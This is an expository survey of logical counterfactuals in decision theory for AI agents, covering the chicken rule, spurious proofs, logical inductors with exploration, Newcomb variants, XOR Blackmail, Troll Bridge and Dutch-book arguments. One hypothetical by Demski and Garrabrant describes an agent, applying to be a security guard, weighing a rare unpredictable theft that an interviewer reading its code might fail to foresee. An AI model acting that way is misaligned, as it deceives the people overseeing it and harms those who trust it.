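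If PA is sound, the rule never makes the agent do anything foolish, because the condition that triggers it never occurs. An observer who assumes that PA is sound can prove that A takes one box. PA cannot prove this, because A consults an oracle and PA can retrace the run of a halting program only if the program doesn't. The agent's decision therefore comes after everything it can prove and after the consequences of each action. The designer has imposed this learning order by preventing the agent from learning its decision until it acts.

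The rule also works without an oracle if the designer knows roughly how long the honest proofs are. Suppose each takes at most 500 lines, and the agent checks proofs in order of length. It will decide by the time it has checked all proofs of up to 500 lines, so any spurious proof that could mislead it can have at most 500 lines. Combining a spurious proof with the honest one for the same action refutes that action in little more than 1,000 lines. If the agent first looks for refutations of up to, say, 1,100 lines and takes any action it finds refuted, then no such refutation can exist, so the spurious proof can't exist either.

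This suggests a version of Garrabrant's conjecture in which ψ is a consequence of φ if a particular search finds a proof of "φ implies ψ" before one of "φ implies not-ψ". The chicken rule keeps refutations of the agent's own actions from interfering with that search, but what counts as a consequence now depends on the search. When a commenter suggested that a conditional is silly if the shortest way to prove it is to refute its antecedent, Slepnev replied that he could defeat this criterion by altering the formal system to make some proofs longer. A proof that the agent behaves well would then have to depend on the exact order in which the agent lists proofs, and he knew no way to reason formally about that.

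Benson-Tilsen has other doubts about the rule. The agent seems to sabotage its own self-knowledge, and it is unclear whether an agent that could rewrite its code would keep the rule.

### Agents that know their search order

Benson-Tilsen then asks what happens if an agent knows its search order and has no chicken rule. His agent has finitely many actions and an oracle for PA. The payoff depends only on which action it takes, and PA proves the true payoff of each action. For each action, the agent goes down a list of possible payoffs and stores the first one that PA proves the action yields. It then takes the action with the highest stored payoff, breaking ties in favor of the highest-numbered action.

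The stored value is always either the true payoff or the first value on the list. If the agent stores a false value, PA proves two different payoffs for the action and therefore proves that the agent doesn't take it. PA then proves every conditional about taking that action, so the answer to the first question on the list is yes.

So only an action's true payoff and the first value on its list matter. Say that one action dominates another if its true payoff and its first listed value are both higher than the first value on the other's list. Benson-Tilsen calls an action safe if it dominates every action with a higher true payoff and no action with a lower true payoff dominates it. All these comparisons use the same tie-breaking rule. He proves that exactly one action is safe and that the agent takes it. A single pass through the actions is enough to find it.

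For the two notes, the theorem gives these results:

| First value checked for the $5 | First value checked for the $10 | What the agent takes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | the $5 |
| 0 | 0 | whichever note has the higher number |
| 5 | 10 | the $10 |
| 10 | 10 | the $10 |

In the top row, suppose PA proves that the agent will not take the $10. The agent then stores 0 for the $10 and 5 for the $5, so it takes the $5. Since a proof that the agent will not take the $10 would make that statement true, PA proves it by Löb's theorem. When both lists start with 0, a similar argument applies to whichever note has the lower number. The agent may therefore lose $5 because of how the designer happened to number the notes.

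In the bottom row, a false yes to the question about 10 would make the action attractive, so it could not lead the agent to reject the $10. More generally, Benson-Tilsen shows that an agent does best if every list starts with a value at least as high as any possible payoff. This works like the chicken rule. If PA refuted an action, the agent would store the top value for it. The agent would then take some action with a stored top value, and unless that value was the action's true payoff, PA would have proved a falsehood.

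He concludes that "playing chicken" in this way is the only search strategy that guarantees the best payoff when the designer knows only the actions and the possible payoffs. Consider the action whose list starts with the lowest value, and suppose that some possible payoff is higher than that value. If another action in fact yields that higher payoff, it dominates the first, so the agent will never take the first, even if its payoff would be higher still. The proof assumes that such higher payoffs are possible, so there are a few exceptions when the possible payoffs are few and known, but none when the designer does not know how large the payoffs can be.

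One could avoid the problem by asking what other programs would earn in the agent's place. This gives the correct payoffs here, because the payoffs depend only on the action. Benson-Tilsen does not adopt this approach, because he wants to understand agents that can recognize copies of themselves by deduction, and replacing the agent with another program loses that link between the agent and its copies.

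The agent that Soares and Fallenstein describe plays chicken without a separate rule for it. It starts with the best possible outcome and checks, for each action in turn, whether PA proves that the action leads to it. It moves to the next-best outcome only if PA proves this for none of the actions. If PA proved that the agent doesn't take some action, it would also prove that the action leads to the best outcome. The agent would then take either that action, which would contradict PA, or another one that provably leads to the best outcome, in which case the spurious proof does no harm.

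The same search misjudges the program that always outputs Low, as an earlier example showed. The search works for the agent because finding a refutation of one of its own actions can change what the agent does. Finding one for another program's action doesn't change what that program does, so nothing prevents the refutation from existing. An order that an agent can safely use for its own choices may therefore be useless for judging the choices of others.

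### When the rule affects the payoff

Fallenstein found that playing chicken can itself distort a counterfactual. In the problem already described, action 2 yields 5, while action 1 yields 0 if PA proves that the agent will not take it, and 10 otherwise. The agent here works from the best outcome to the worst, and P is the sentence "if the agent takes action 1, PA proves that it does not".

1. Suppose PA proves P. By the payoff rule, PA then proves that action 1 pays 0.
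2. PA easily proves that action 2 pays 5, so the search ends by the time it reaches that question. The agent therefore takes action 1 only if PA proves that action 1 pays 10 or that it pays 5.
3. In either case, PA also proves that action 1 pays 0. Since one action cannot have two payoffs, PA proves that the agent does not take action 1.
4. So if PA proves P, then P is true. PA can verify this argument, so by Löb's theorem it proves P.

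PA therefore proves that action 1 yields 0, and the agent takes action 2. But a program that always took action 1 without reasoning would get 10, because PA is consistent and cannot disprove that the program takes action 1.

Fallenstein explains the error by the impossible worlds the agent consults. Each world is a model of PA, a structure in which PA's axioms hold. The ordinary numbers are one model. Others also contain infinitely large "numbers", some of which can stand for "proofs" that nobody could write down. The agent accepts "action 1 yields u" if this holds in every model where it takes action 1. For an action it does not actually take, the only such models contain a "proof" that it won't take the action, which triggers the chicken rule. Considering the action only in these models is usually harmless, but here the payoff depends on whether such a proof exists.

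In Fallenstein's problem, PA proves exactly one payoff for each action, so the agent gets no warning that something is wrong. By contrast, in a game that rewards action 1 if PA is consistent and action 2 otherwise, PA cannot determine the payoff of either action, so the agent falls back on a default and a designer can see that it is guessing. An agent that reasons in a stronger system can avoid the mistake in Fallenstein's problem, but one can then rewrite the problem to refer to that system. Eisenstat's counterexample to Garrabrant's conjecture uses a similar connection between an agent's action and the consistency of PA.

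### Prices on day n

In proof search, a sentence is either proved or not yet proved. A logical inductor also gives sentences probabilities, expressed as market prices, which can change gradually before a proof is found. Each day, a theorem prover adds newly proved sentences to a list, and a growing collection of simple trading programs places orders that depend on the prices. The inductor sets the day's prices so that the traders, as a group, can gain almost nothing from those orders, however the undecided sentences turn out. As a result, no trader that runs reasonably fast can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss.

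This guarantee lets the inductor believe a pattern before it has a proof. Suppose every program in a long series outputs 0, but running program k takes 2^k steps. By day 100, the prover may have finished only the first few programs. A trader could still buy shares in "program k outputs 0" whenever the price is below $0.99. Each share eventually pays $1, so if the price stayed low for program after program, the trader's profits would grow without limit. The price must therefore approach $1 as k increases, long before the prover reaches the later programs.

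The prices on day n define a stage of logical time for the agent. A sentence with a price near 0 or 1 is effectively settled at that stage, even if it has no proof, and a sentence with a price of 0.5 is open. The order in which sentences settle need not match the order in which the agent's prover proves them. It also depends on how the inductor weights its traders and on which theorems the prover supplies first. Differences between inductors matter less in the long run, since every logical inductor learns to anticipate theorems as quickly as any proof system can produce them. But an agent has to decide on a particular day, when another inductor's prices may be quite different.

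To evaluate an action, an agent can divide the expected payoff from worlds where it takes the action by the probability that it takes it. Suppose action 1 pays either 10 or 0, and action 2 certainly pays 5. With invented prices:

| | Early day | Late day |
|---|---|---|
| Price of "the agent takes action 1" | 0.4 | 0.001 |
| Price of "the agent takes action 1 and gets 10" | 0.36 | 0.0009 |
| Expected payoff of action 1 | 9 | 9 |
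| Expected payoff if the price in the second row is 0.0005 too low | 8.99 | 4 |

On the early day, the agent does not know what it will do, and a small pricing error barely affects the result. On the late day, it is almost sure that it will not take action 1, and the same error makes action 1 look worse than action 2. The market may never correct this, because the agent now takes action 2. A share in "the agent takes action 1 and gets 10" therefore pays nothing, and a trader who bought it because it was underpriced would lose money. If both prices reach zero, the expected payoff of action 1 is 0/0.

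The agent could decide from the early day's prices, or it could keep every action's probability from getting too close to zero. A common way to do the latter is to explore, which means sometimes taking an action that does not look best. The agent must not be able to predict when it will explore. Demski and Garrabrant note that if it could, it might treat exploration as a separate case and learn nothing from it about ordinary choices.

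A self-referential sentence provides this unpredictability. Let S be "today's price of this sentence is below 0.01". If the price is below 0.01, S is true and a share of S pays $1, so traders want to buy. Otherwise, S is false and they want to sell. The inductor therefore learns to price such sentences at about 0.01, and they are true on roughly 1% of days, with no pattern that an efficient trader can exploit. On those days, the agent explores by taking the action it least expects to take when exploring. With two actions, it takes each at least 0.5% of the time in the long run.

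A closely related method is to take any action whose probability falls below 0.01, which is the chicken rule with strong belief in place of proof. Benson-Tilsen warns that if the rule applies only when an action's probability is exactly zero, the probability may become infinitesimal instead, which is hardly better. A proof-searching agent only threatens to take a refuted action and never has to do so if PA is sound, but an exploring agent sometimes takes bad actions.

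An agent can also learn the wrong lesson from exploration. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent applying for a job as a security guard. The interviewer can read its source code and wants someone who will not steal. A rare, unpredictable theft might be profitable, because the interviewer may fail to foresee it or may excuse it as an anomaly. But an agent with a settled policy of stealing would not be hired. An agent that learned about theft only by exploring would learn what happens when it steals unexpectedly, not what happens when it is the kind of agent that steals.

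### Causal and evidential agents with logical inductors

Abram Demski compares two agents that combine a logical inductor with exploration. The evidential agent, LIEDT, chooses the action with the highest expected payoff conditional on taking that action. The causal agent, LICDT, conditions instead on taking the action while exploring. Exploring at random is supposed to remove any correlation between an action and the agent's reasons for taking it, as in a randomized experiment.

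Suppose that in Newcomb's problem the opaque box can hold 10, the other box holds 1, and the predictor uses the same inductor as the agent. If the day's price of "the agent takes one box" is p, the predictor fills the opaque box with probability p. Taking both boxes then has an expected payoff of 10p + 1, and taking one has an expected payoff of 10p. The inductor already has the price p, so the agent's action gives it no further evidence about the opaque box's contents. The evidential agent therefore learns to take both boxes, although evidential decision theory usually recommends taking one. If p falls to 0.005 because the agent takes one box only when exploring, the agent earns about 1.05. If it always took one box, p would approach 1 and it would earn about 10.

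If the predictor knows the agent's action exactly, p becomes 1 when the agent takes one box and 0 when it takes both. One-boxing is then worth 9 more than two-boxing, and both agents take one box. The causal agent does so because, whenever it explores by taking one box, it finds that box full.

In XOR Blackmail, each round has a 1% chance of a disaster that costs the agent 2. A researcher who can predict both the disaster and the agent sends a letter demanding a payment of 1, but only if exactly one of two things is true (the "XOR" in the name): the disaster happens, or the agent would pay on receiving the letter. Paying does not prevent the disaster.

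An agent that always refuses gets the letter only when there is a disaster, and loses 0.02 per round on average. An agent that always pays gets the letter in the 99% of rounds without a disaster and loses 1 each time. In the other 1%, it suffers the disaster without getting a letter, so its average loss is 1.01 per round. Causal decision theory usually recommends refusing, since paying has no effect on the disaster. Evidential decision theory usually recommends paying, since paying after a letter is evidence that there is no disaster.

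Demski proved that the causal agent with a logical inductor learns to pay. Whenever it receives the letter, it loses 1 and there is no disaster if it explores by paying, but it loses 2 and there is a disaster if it explores by refusing. Paying therefore appears to prevent disasters. But the exploration is not a properly randomized experiment, because the researcher knows what the agent will do and selects the rounds in which the letter arrives.

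Both results follow a pattern that Demski calls the law of logical causality. If learning about an event would change the probability that the agent assigns to its own action, the agent must treat the event as downstream of that action. The agent therefore treats a forecast based on its own prices as fixed, since it learns nothing new from it, but treats a forecast by somebody who knows more as varying with its action. Demski claims, without a complete proof, that both agents take one box and pay the blackmailer when the predictor is perfect, and take both boxes and refuse to pay when the predictor knows no more than they do.

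This ordering makes the direction of dependence clearly relative to an agent. Two agents with different inductors could face the same predictor, and the better-informed one might hold the forecast fixed while the other treats it as depending on its choice. In Newcomb's problem, the better-informed agent would then earn less. The direction also comes from what the agent can predict about itself, which need not match what would happen if it adopted a different policy. In XOR Blackmail, the agent loses nearly 1 per round because of this mismatch.

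Demski thinks the two agents agree whenever the environment treats exploration like any other choice. He has proved this only for a simple case, where the payoff depends only on the action. The assumption about exploration can fail badly, as in the Troll Bridge problem, where the payoff depends on the mechanism that makes the agent explore.

He later noticed that the choice of exploration method could reverse the result in XOR Blackmail. Suppose the agent takes a different action whenever it is more than 99% sure of what it will do, and disasters happen in only one round in a million. If the agent paid in at least 1% of rounds, almost every letter would come from a round without a disaster, so an agent that received one would be more than 99% sure it was about to pay. The rule would then make it refuse. The agent therefore refuses in most cases, which is the better policy, but it does so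 because it is too confident that it will pay.

The same rule fails badly in the version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. A perfect predictor fills the large box only if the agent will leave the small one. After seeing the large box full often enough, the agent becomes nearly certain that it will take one box whenever it sees the large box full. The rule, which makes the agent's action hard for the agent itself to predict, then makes it take both. The perfect predictor can still foresee this, so from then on the agent finds the large box empty.

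### Partial information as logical time

A count of days puts all of an agent's states in a single sequence. *Against Time in Agent Models* argues that this is the wrong structure for systems made of many parts. When two computer processes run in parallel, each has a definite order of steps, but there may be no fixed order between a step in one and a step in the other. Unlike a single timeline, a partial order can leave such steps unordered.

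In a comment on the post, Nesov suggested using the same structure for logical time. Suppose the agent is interested in the outputs of two programs, f and g. Knowing neither output comes before knowing only f's and before knowing only g's, and each of those comes before knowing both. But knowing only f's output comes neither before nor after knowing only g's. Two agents can learn the outputs in different orders and still agree on how these states of knowledge are ordered.

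Nesov based the idea on topology, where a space consists of points and certain sets of points called open sets. He treated points as partial observations of a computation, and open sets as propositions about it. Point B is later than point A if every open set that contains A also contains B, which means that every proposition true at A is still true at B. "The program has printed a 7" can therefore be one of these propositions, but "The program has not yet printed anything" cannot, because further observation may make it false.

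Domain theory, a mathematical account of what programs compute, already uses spaces of this kind. Physical time can fit the same scheme if the open sets are the regions of spacetime that contain the whole future of each of their points. The resulting order is that of possible physical influence, which is also partial.

A logical inductor's prices do not fit this scheme as they stand. A sentence priced at 0.9 today may fall to 0.2 tomorrow, so "the price is above 0.8" can become false. Nesov therefore distinguishes how far an agent has observed a computation from how much the agent can say about it. An inductor's prices are estimates of what further observation would reveal, and the agent can revise them without observing more of the computation.

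Nesov hoped that an agent could avoid spurious proofs by reasoning at the moment of decision without using anything that comes after it. Suppose A has not yet produced an output. In the space of possible observations, "A has output 1" and "A has output 2" both come after this state, although the mathematics allows only one of them. The agent can therefore consider both without first deriving a contradiction, which is what it needed the chicken rule for.

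But the order does not determine what else changes. If the predictor's program calls A and copies the answer, each output of A determines the forecast. If the predictor uses a separate shortcut S, the space also contains states where A outputs 1 and S forecasts 2. As with impossible worlds, the agent still has to choose between keeping the forecast and keeping the theorem that A and S agree. When Demski pressed for details in the discussion, Nesov replied that he had only a sense of direction and a lot of theory to study.

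## Whether counterfactuals answer to anything outside the agent

When an agent supposes that its output is different, it can keep either the shortcut predictor's forecast, as a two-boxer does, or the theorem that the forecast always matches the output, as a one-boxer does. Nesov's order of observations does not determine which it should keep. Whether either agent is mistaken depends on whether a logical counterfactual can be true or false independently of the agent who uses it.

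### Facts for the agent to find

Functional decision theory fits best with the view that an agent's counterfactuals can be wrong by a standard outside the agent. An agent with the wrong graph of logical dependencies chooses badly even if it calculates perfectly. Yudkowsky and Soares treat the lack of a method for finding the right graph as an open problem, not as evidence that no graph is right.

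The view that logical counterfactuals answer to facts outside the agent explains why some answers seem plainly wrong, such as the claim that a different action would have changed a digit of π. But nobody has identified those facts. Proof length gives the wrong answer about the payoff that depends on the digit, and grounding does not determine which node a decision sets.

### What the agent knows

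Eisenstat raised a different possibility, that counterfactuals are relative to a state of knowledge, when he discussed his counterexample to Garrabrant's conjecture. In the counterexample, a risky action pays 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if it is not. People who know PA is consistent conclude that the action would have paid 10. Someone who reasons only in PA does not know this, and might think that taking the action would make PA inconsistent and pay 0. Both answers could be right if each is relative to what the reasoner knows.

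Eisenstat distrusted this defence. Limited knowledge could explain why someone reasoning in PA has no answer, but the conjecture gives a definite one. It also gives the action a way to control arithmetic that nobody had put into the example.

Chris Leong's *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals* also holds that logical counterfactuals concern an agent's knowledge of the world more than the world itself. In one of Leong's examples, two people each choose A or B. A predictor knows that each person would choose A if told either "the other person will choose A" or "the other person will choose the same as you". Someone who hears the first message treats the other person's choice as fixed, while someone who hears the second treats it as varying with their own. If the predictor sends each person a different message, both messages are true, but only one person sees a dependence between the choices.

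The example shows that knowledge affects which combinations of choices a person can consider, but it doesn't show that knowledge creates dependence. The second message leaves out why the choices match. Yudkowsky's agent also knew that its move would match the word on a piece of paper, and it still could not change the word.

Leong's fuller proposal is about forgetting. A "raw counterfactual" is a complete and consistent way the world could be, given what the agent knows. Surgery doesn't produce a raw counterfactual, because it makes a person who has been a defector up to the moment of choice suddenly cooperate for no reason. Leong regards surgery as a useful approximation that fails when the person's past affects the payoff, as it does in Newcomb's problem.

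Sometimes the agent knows so much that only one option is consistent. An agent that sees the million in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, and knows that the predictor is perfect, can infer that it will take one box. Leong has the agent erase both what it sees and what it knows about its own decision, which leaves two consistent cases. A one-boxer sees a full box and gets $1,000,000, and a two-boxer sees an empty one and gets $1,000. Since a two-boxer can never face a full box, Leong has the predictor work out how the agent's program would respond to an input that represents one, even if that input describes an impossible situation.

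The same method works for the choice between the $5 and $10 notes. The agent forgets everything about itself except that it takes the $5 with some probability p. Its expected payoff is 5p + 10(1 − p), or 10 − 5p, which is highest when p is 0. If it had remembered that it maximises money, taking the $10 would have been the only consistent option, leaving it nothing to decide.

An agent can also erase too much of what it knows about itself. Suppose that one-boxers later choose between $1,000 and $2,000, while two-boxers choose between nothing and $10 million. An agent that has forgotten how it makes decisions cannot say what one-boxing is worth, because one-boxers will differ in their later choices. Leong solves this by comparing complete policies. The best one-boxing policy earns $1,002,000 and the best two-boxing policy earns $10,001,000.

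Leong concludes that logical counterfactuals are about knowing which information to erase. To know this, the agent must already know what depends on its decision, as with the forgetting operator in *Operationalizing FDT*. In Drescher's version of the problem, the agent would have to decide whether to erase what it has inferred about a digit of π. Leong describes the substitute program as similar to the real one in ways still to be specified. A rule for choosing those similarities would have to include much of the missing account of dependence.

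### Beliefs that only have to cohere

People could develop probability theory without agreeing on which beliefs are correct, because its axioms require only that beliefs be consistent with each other. For instance, the probabilities of a sentence and its negation must add up to 1. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021), Demski describes a subjective theory that treats counterfactuals in the same way. He attributes it to Eisenstat, who favoured a version of it for some time.

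The minimal version mainly requires that if an agent believes taking action B would lead to A, and it takes B, then it accepts that A happens. An agent can therefore test a counterfactual belief by acting on it. Further axioms are possible, but Demski calls this version permissive because the axioms must be weak enough to let a rational agent take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

A permissive agent can hold beliefs about actions it is certain not to take, so it needs no chicken rule. It also doesn't have to explore at random. It experiments when it expects the benefit of the information to outweigh any loss from the experiment. This matters if one of its options is a button that destroys the world, because an agent that explored every option with a fixed probability would eventually press it.

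Demski contrasts the permissive theory with an inferential theory, in which an agent considers an action by adding it to what it knows and seeing what follows. Evidential decision theory does this with probabilities, and proof-searching agents do it with axioms. He now rejects both theories as they stand. The permissive theory allows an agent to accept bets that are certain to lose money, and the inferential theory fails in the Troll Bridge problem.

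### No fact of the matter

Jessica Taylor, in *Two Alternatives to Logical Counterfactuals*, denies that there are any logical counterfactuals to get right. She imagines a robot that learns its own source code, feels free to do X or Y, and does X. Later it runs the code and finds that the code outputs X. If the robot still says it could have done Y, it has to imagine a world in which the same code outputs Y. Nobody has a good account of such worlds, and Taylor thinks that in a sense nobody could, because enough reasoning about them always reaches a contradiction.

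Her first alternative is counterfactual nonrealism, the view that there is only the sequence of the agent's actions and observations, and no fact about what would have happened otherwise. Before acting, the agent does not know what it will do, so it can ask which payoffs follow logically from each action. Once it has worked out its action, every conditional about the other actions becomes true by explosion, so the conditionals are useful only while the agent is uncertain.

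This account doesn't require impossible worlds, but Taylor acknowledges two problems with it. It allows spurious proofs, which an agent would probably have to block by playing chicken. It also makes judging another agent hard, because an observer who has already computed that agent's action has no useful conditionals left.

Taylor came to prefer a second alternative, which she calls policy-dependent source code. A policy specifies what the agent would do after every possible series of observations. If the robot had done Y, its policy would have been different, so its code would have been different, and it would have read that different code. This imagined world is consistent, but it differs from the actual one as far back as the programmers who wrote the code. The view rejects logical counterfactuals but keeps counterfactuals about policies.

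In the discussion below the post, Demski objected that such worlds may be too different from the actual one to guide a choice. Suppose an agent has learned from long experience that going left yields 10 and going right yields 5. A program that went right despite this experience might exist mainly in strange worlds, where going right yields 100. The agent would then go right because of the payoff in those worlds. Taylor answered that the rival view requires an even stranger supposition, that a program known to maximise its payoff goes right when left is plainly better. It is easier to believe that the agent does not maximise its payoff.

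Taylor answers by defending the plausibility of her worlds, but Demski's objection is about their relevance. An agent can correctly identify which world would contain a program that goes right and still learn nothing about what it would gain by going right in its actual situation. Taylor acknowledged that the worlds could be problematically strange and compared the case to the smoking problem, where evidential reasoning treats an action as a sign of what kind of agent one is.

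### Troll Bridge

The Troll Bridge problem separates these views more sharply than Newcomb's problem does. An agent can cross a bridge or wade through a stream, and a troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses for a bad reason. The payoff is 0 for wading, 10 for crossing safely, and −10 for crossing when the troll blows up the bridge. In the first version, the troll blows up the bridge exactly when the agent crosses and PA, the system in which the agent reasons, is inconsistent. Demski's *Troll Bridge* credits the results to Eisenstat, who devised the problem as an argument against proof-length counterfactuals.

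In a simple version, the agent crosses if PA proves that the agent gets 10 if it crosses, and otherwise wades. Like the agent that Soares and Fallenstein describe, it plays chicken without a separate rule for doing so. Let P be the sentence "if the agent crosses, it gets −10".

1. Suppose that PA proves P and that the agent crosses.
2. The agent acts only on what PA proves about payoffs. Since P gives it no reason to cross, PA must also have proved that crossing pays 10.
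3. PA therefore proves two payoffs for crossing, and so proves that the agent does not cross. But PA can also verify that the agent's search succeeded, which proves that the agent does cross. PA is inconsistent.
4. The troll blows up the bridge, and the agent gets −10.
5. So if PA proves P, then P is true. PA can follow this argument, and by Löb's theorem it proves P.

The agent wades, which is defensible because it cannot prove that the bridge is safe. But its certainty that the bridge would have exploded seems wrong, since PA is consistent and a program that simply crossed would have collected 10.

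One commenter thought the reasoning was sane, because an agent that crossed must have proved that crossing was safe, and so proved its own consistency, which only an inconsistent reasoner can do. Demski replied by comparing the agent to a chess player, who should work out where a move leads before deciding that only a mad person would make it. Otherwise she might reject a good move just because it looks mad, when her own avoidance of the move is all that makes it look that way.

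The error is harder to excuse in a version with probabilities. The agent now takes the action with the higher expected payoff, except that it crosses at once if it gives crossing a probability of zero. The troll punishes only crossings that happen through this exception. If the agent can prove P, its expected payoff from crossing is −10, so it would cross only through the exception, and the troll would punish it. P is therefore true if it is provable, and by Löb's theorem it is provable.

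An agent that gave a bad crossing a 1% chance should value crossing at 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 10, or 9.8. This agent values it at −10 because it treats the explosion as certain, so it would refuse even if the penalty for an explosion were only a millionth of a unit. Demski reports that an exploring agent with a logical inductor may cross safely for a long time and then stop when it finds the proof. An agent that learns only from rewards can also fail if the troll punishes exploration, but it crosses every time if it starts with enough confidence in the bridge.

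An agent that uses surgery rejects step 2. It sets its output to "cross", holds the consistency of PA fixed, and expects a utility of about 10. A proof of P would not stop it from crossing, so its crossing would not be a sign that PA is inconsistent. Demski points out that any theory with a separate notion of counterfactual can avoid the problem this way, whether its arrows are physical or logical. This requires a graph in which PA's consistency does not depend on the agent's action. Nobody doubts that independence, but the agent still needs some basis for building it into the graph.

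On the subjective theory, the same step fails for a different reason. A permissive agent can prove P and still believe that crossing would yield 10, because a proof about what its crossing implies does not constrain its counterfactual beliefs. The agent needs no fact about dependence to justify this belief, but the theory equally allows an agent to believe that crossing would yield −10.

Erasure also blocks step 2, since an agent that has forgotten its code cannot infer from its crossing what PA has proved. In the first version of the problem, it can compare programs that cross with programs that wade, and every program that crosses gets 10. In the version with probabilities, the troll responds to the reason for crossing, so some programs that cross get 10 and others get −10. The agent must then remember enough of its reasoning to know which kind of program it is, and that memory may restore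 the proof.

A nonrealist who relies on logical implication has no reason to reject any step of the Troll Bridge argument, and Taylor concedes that the argument is a problem for agents that play chicken. Policy-dependent source code blocks the appeal to the agent's code in step 2, because an agent that crossed would have had different code. But Taylor adds that much depends on how one imagines the different code. If it contains a special instruction to cross this bridge, that instruction may be the sort of bad reason for crossing that the troll punishes.

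Every version of Troll Bridge that defeats a logical reasoner uses some form of the chicken rule. Dropping the rule would bring back ordinary spurious proofs, which are much more common than trolls. Demski allows that the problem may be too hard to solve and that agents may have to remain vulnerable to it.

### Bets against mismatched expectations

Betting arguments are one way to look for constraints on counterfactuals beyond coherence. A Dutch book is a set of bets that an agent accepts one by one but that together guarantee a loss. Demski's *Dutch-Booking CDT* constructs one against an agent whose counterfactual expectations differ from its conditional expectations, which evidential decision theory uses.

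His example is Death in Damascus. Death has predicted whether the agent will stay in the city or run, and waits in the predicted place. The predictions are reliable, so once the agent learns which action it will take, it expects to die. A causal agent treats Death's location as already fixed. It ends up choosing each action with 50% probability and, while choosing, expects a 50% chance of surviving either one.

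As part of the choice, Demski offers a side bet that costs 1 and pays 3 if the agent survives. The agent values it at 0.5 × 3 − 1, or 0.5, and accepts. After the agent acts, but before anything else happens, he offers it 0.5 in return for a promise to pay 3 if it survives. The agent now uses its conditional expectations, which give it no chance of surviving, so it accepts again.

| | First bet | Second bet | Total |
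|---|---|---|---|
| **The agent dies** | −1 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| **The agent survives** | +2 | −2.5 | −0.5 |

The agent may foresee the second bet and still take the first, because Demski will offer the second whether or not it takes the first. It would prefer to stop its later self from accepting the second bet, but in this example it cannot.

A commenter doubted that the method works in general. Suppose the left path is worth 0 and the right path −10, and the agent almost never goes right unless a cosmic ray strikes it, in which case it loses another 1,000. Its counterfactual expectation for going right is −10, but its conditional expectation is about −1,010. To profit from the difference, a bookmaker might offer a bet that costs 1 and pays 12 if the agent goes right without being struck. Going right is then worth 1, so the agent goes right because of the bet. Going right is no longer evidence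 of a cosmic ray, so the two expectations no longer differ.

Demski replied that the bets can be small enough not to affect the choice. Suppose the chance of a ray is one in a million. Before choosing, the agent pays a millionth of a unit for a ticket worth about two millionths, which pays 2 units if the agent goes right and a ray strikes. While the agent is choosing, Demski offers it a tenth of a millionth to take on an obligation to pay 2 units in the same case. The agent intends to go left, and by its own counterfactuals it will owe nothing if it does, so it accepts. The ticket and the obligation cancel, so the agent loses 0.9 millionths whatever happens.

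Demski now claims that he can construct a Dutch book against any agent with such a mismatch, provided the agent gives the action nonzero probability. In a related argument, Oesterheld and Conitzer's *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (2021) describes a choice in which causal decision theory recommends an option that loses money on average, then extends it to a Dutch book with bets at different times.

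These arguments connect counterfactuals to the world indirectly. An agent can check its conditional expectations against what happens when it acts, and it can lose bets if its counterfactuals differ from those expectations. But the loss shrinks as the action becomes less probable, and disappears if the agent is certain that it will not take the action. A program that has worked out its own output and is evaluating a different one is in this position. Demski was unsure how much weight Dutch books deserve, since evidential agents also make plans that they later abandon, though nobody can exploit them with these particular bets.

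### Equal in fact but separate under a supposition

The bets seem to favour evidential decision theory, which uses conditional expectations as its counterfactuals, but Troll Bridge counts against it. Demski tries to accommodate both by requiring counterfactual and conditional expectations to agree in every real situation while allowing them to differ inside a hypothetical one.

Suppose an agent's counterfactual and conditional expectations happen to agree, at 10 for crossing the bridge and 0 for wading, so no bookmaker can exploit it. Now suppose, as the Troll Bridge argument does, that PA proves P. The conditional expectation for crossing then falls to −10, but the counterfactual expectation can stay at 10. The agent would therefore still cross, and for a good reason, so the bridge would stand. A proof of P would not make P true, so Löb's theorem no longer applies. Since the argument produces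 no proof of P, the conditional expectation stays at 10 as well, and the two expectations disagree only under the supposition.

Someone could change the troll so that it punishes any agent whose two expectations would differ in this way. Demski thinks this spoils the problem, because such a troll punishes everyone who does not decide as evidential decision theory does, and evidential agents do not cross. Nobody could then cross safely, so refusing to cross would no longer be a mistake.

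The proposal needs a reason for the expectations to agree, and the permissive theory does not provide one. Demski shows this with repeated rounds of Newcomb's problem, in which the small box holds $1 and a perfect predictor puts $10 in the large box if the agent will take only that box. Suppose the agent uses a logical inductor whose traders back two hypotheses. One follows physical causation and holds the prediction fixed, while the other follows logical dependence and lets the prediction vary with the choice.

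| Hypothesis and chance of one-boxing | Payoff expected from one box | Payoff expected from two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Physical, 0% | $0 | $1 |
| Physical, 50% | $5 | $6 |
| Physical, 100% | $10 | $11 |
| Logical, any chance | $10 | $1 |

When the agent's choice is uncertain, the logical hypothesis is right about whichever action the agent takes, but its traders can still lose. Suppose the agent takes one box and receives $10. The physical hypothesis then implies that two boxes would have paid $11. No observation contradicts this, because the agent did not take two boxes. The traders who bet that two boxes would have paid $1 probably lose their money for good, and the agent may keep the physical hypothesis forever.

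Conditional bets would be a fairer test of the logical hypothesis, because the market refunds a bet on the result of taking two boxes if the agent takes one. The usual way to build such bets makes their prices respond to proofs, which brings back the Troll Bridge argument. Demski therefore wants a new kind of conditional bet, whose price need not fall when the agent proves that crossing leads to disaster. This means giving up the standard formula for conditional probability, P(A and B) divided by P(B), even where it is well defined. He calls this a radical step, and he had not built a working version of the bet when he proposed it.

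Demski's solution to Troll Bridge convincingly shows that the two requirements are compatible, but it doesn't yet explain how an agent would come to satisfy both. He also expects it to leave several problems unsolved, including Parfit's Hitchhiker and the transparent Newcomb problem, because they require an agent to set aside what it has learned.

### Judging oneself and judging others

The parties may be answering different questions. In *Third-person counterfactuals*, Fallenstein calls a counterfactual first-person when an agent considers what would happen if it did X while deciding whether to do X, and third-person when an observer considers what would happen if another agent did X while judging whether that agent should have done it. One could then let first-person counterfactuals depend on the agent's knowledge and hold that only third-person ones have objective answers.

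This division explains Eisenstat's two answers. An observer who knows that PA is consistent says that the risky action would have yielded 10, while the agent cannot prove PA's consistency and has to decide without knowing it. Leong similarly distinguishes asking which decision earns the most from asking which decision earns the most for an agent that already knows it maximises its earnings. The second question may have only one consistent answer.

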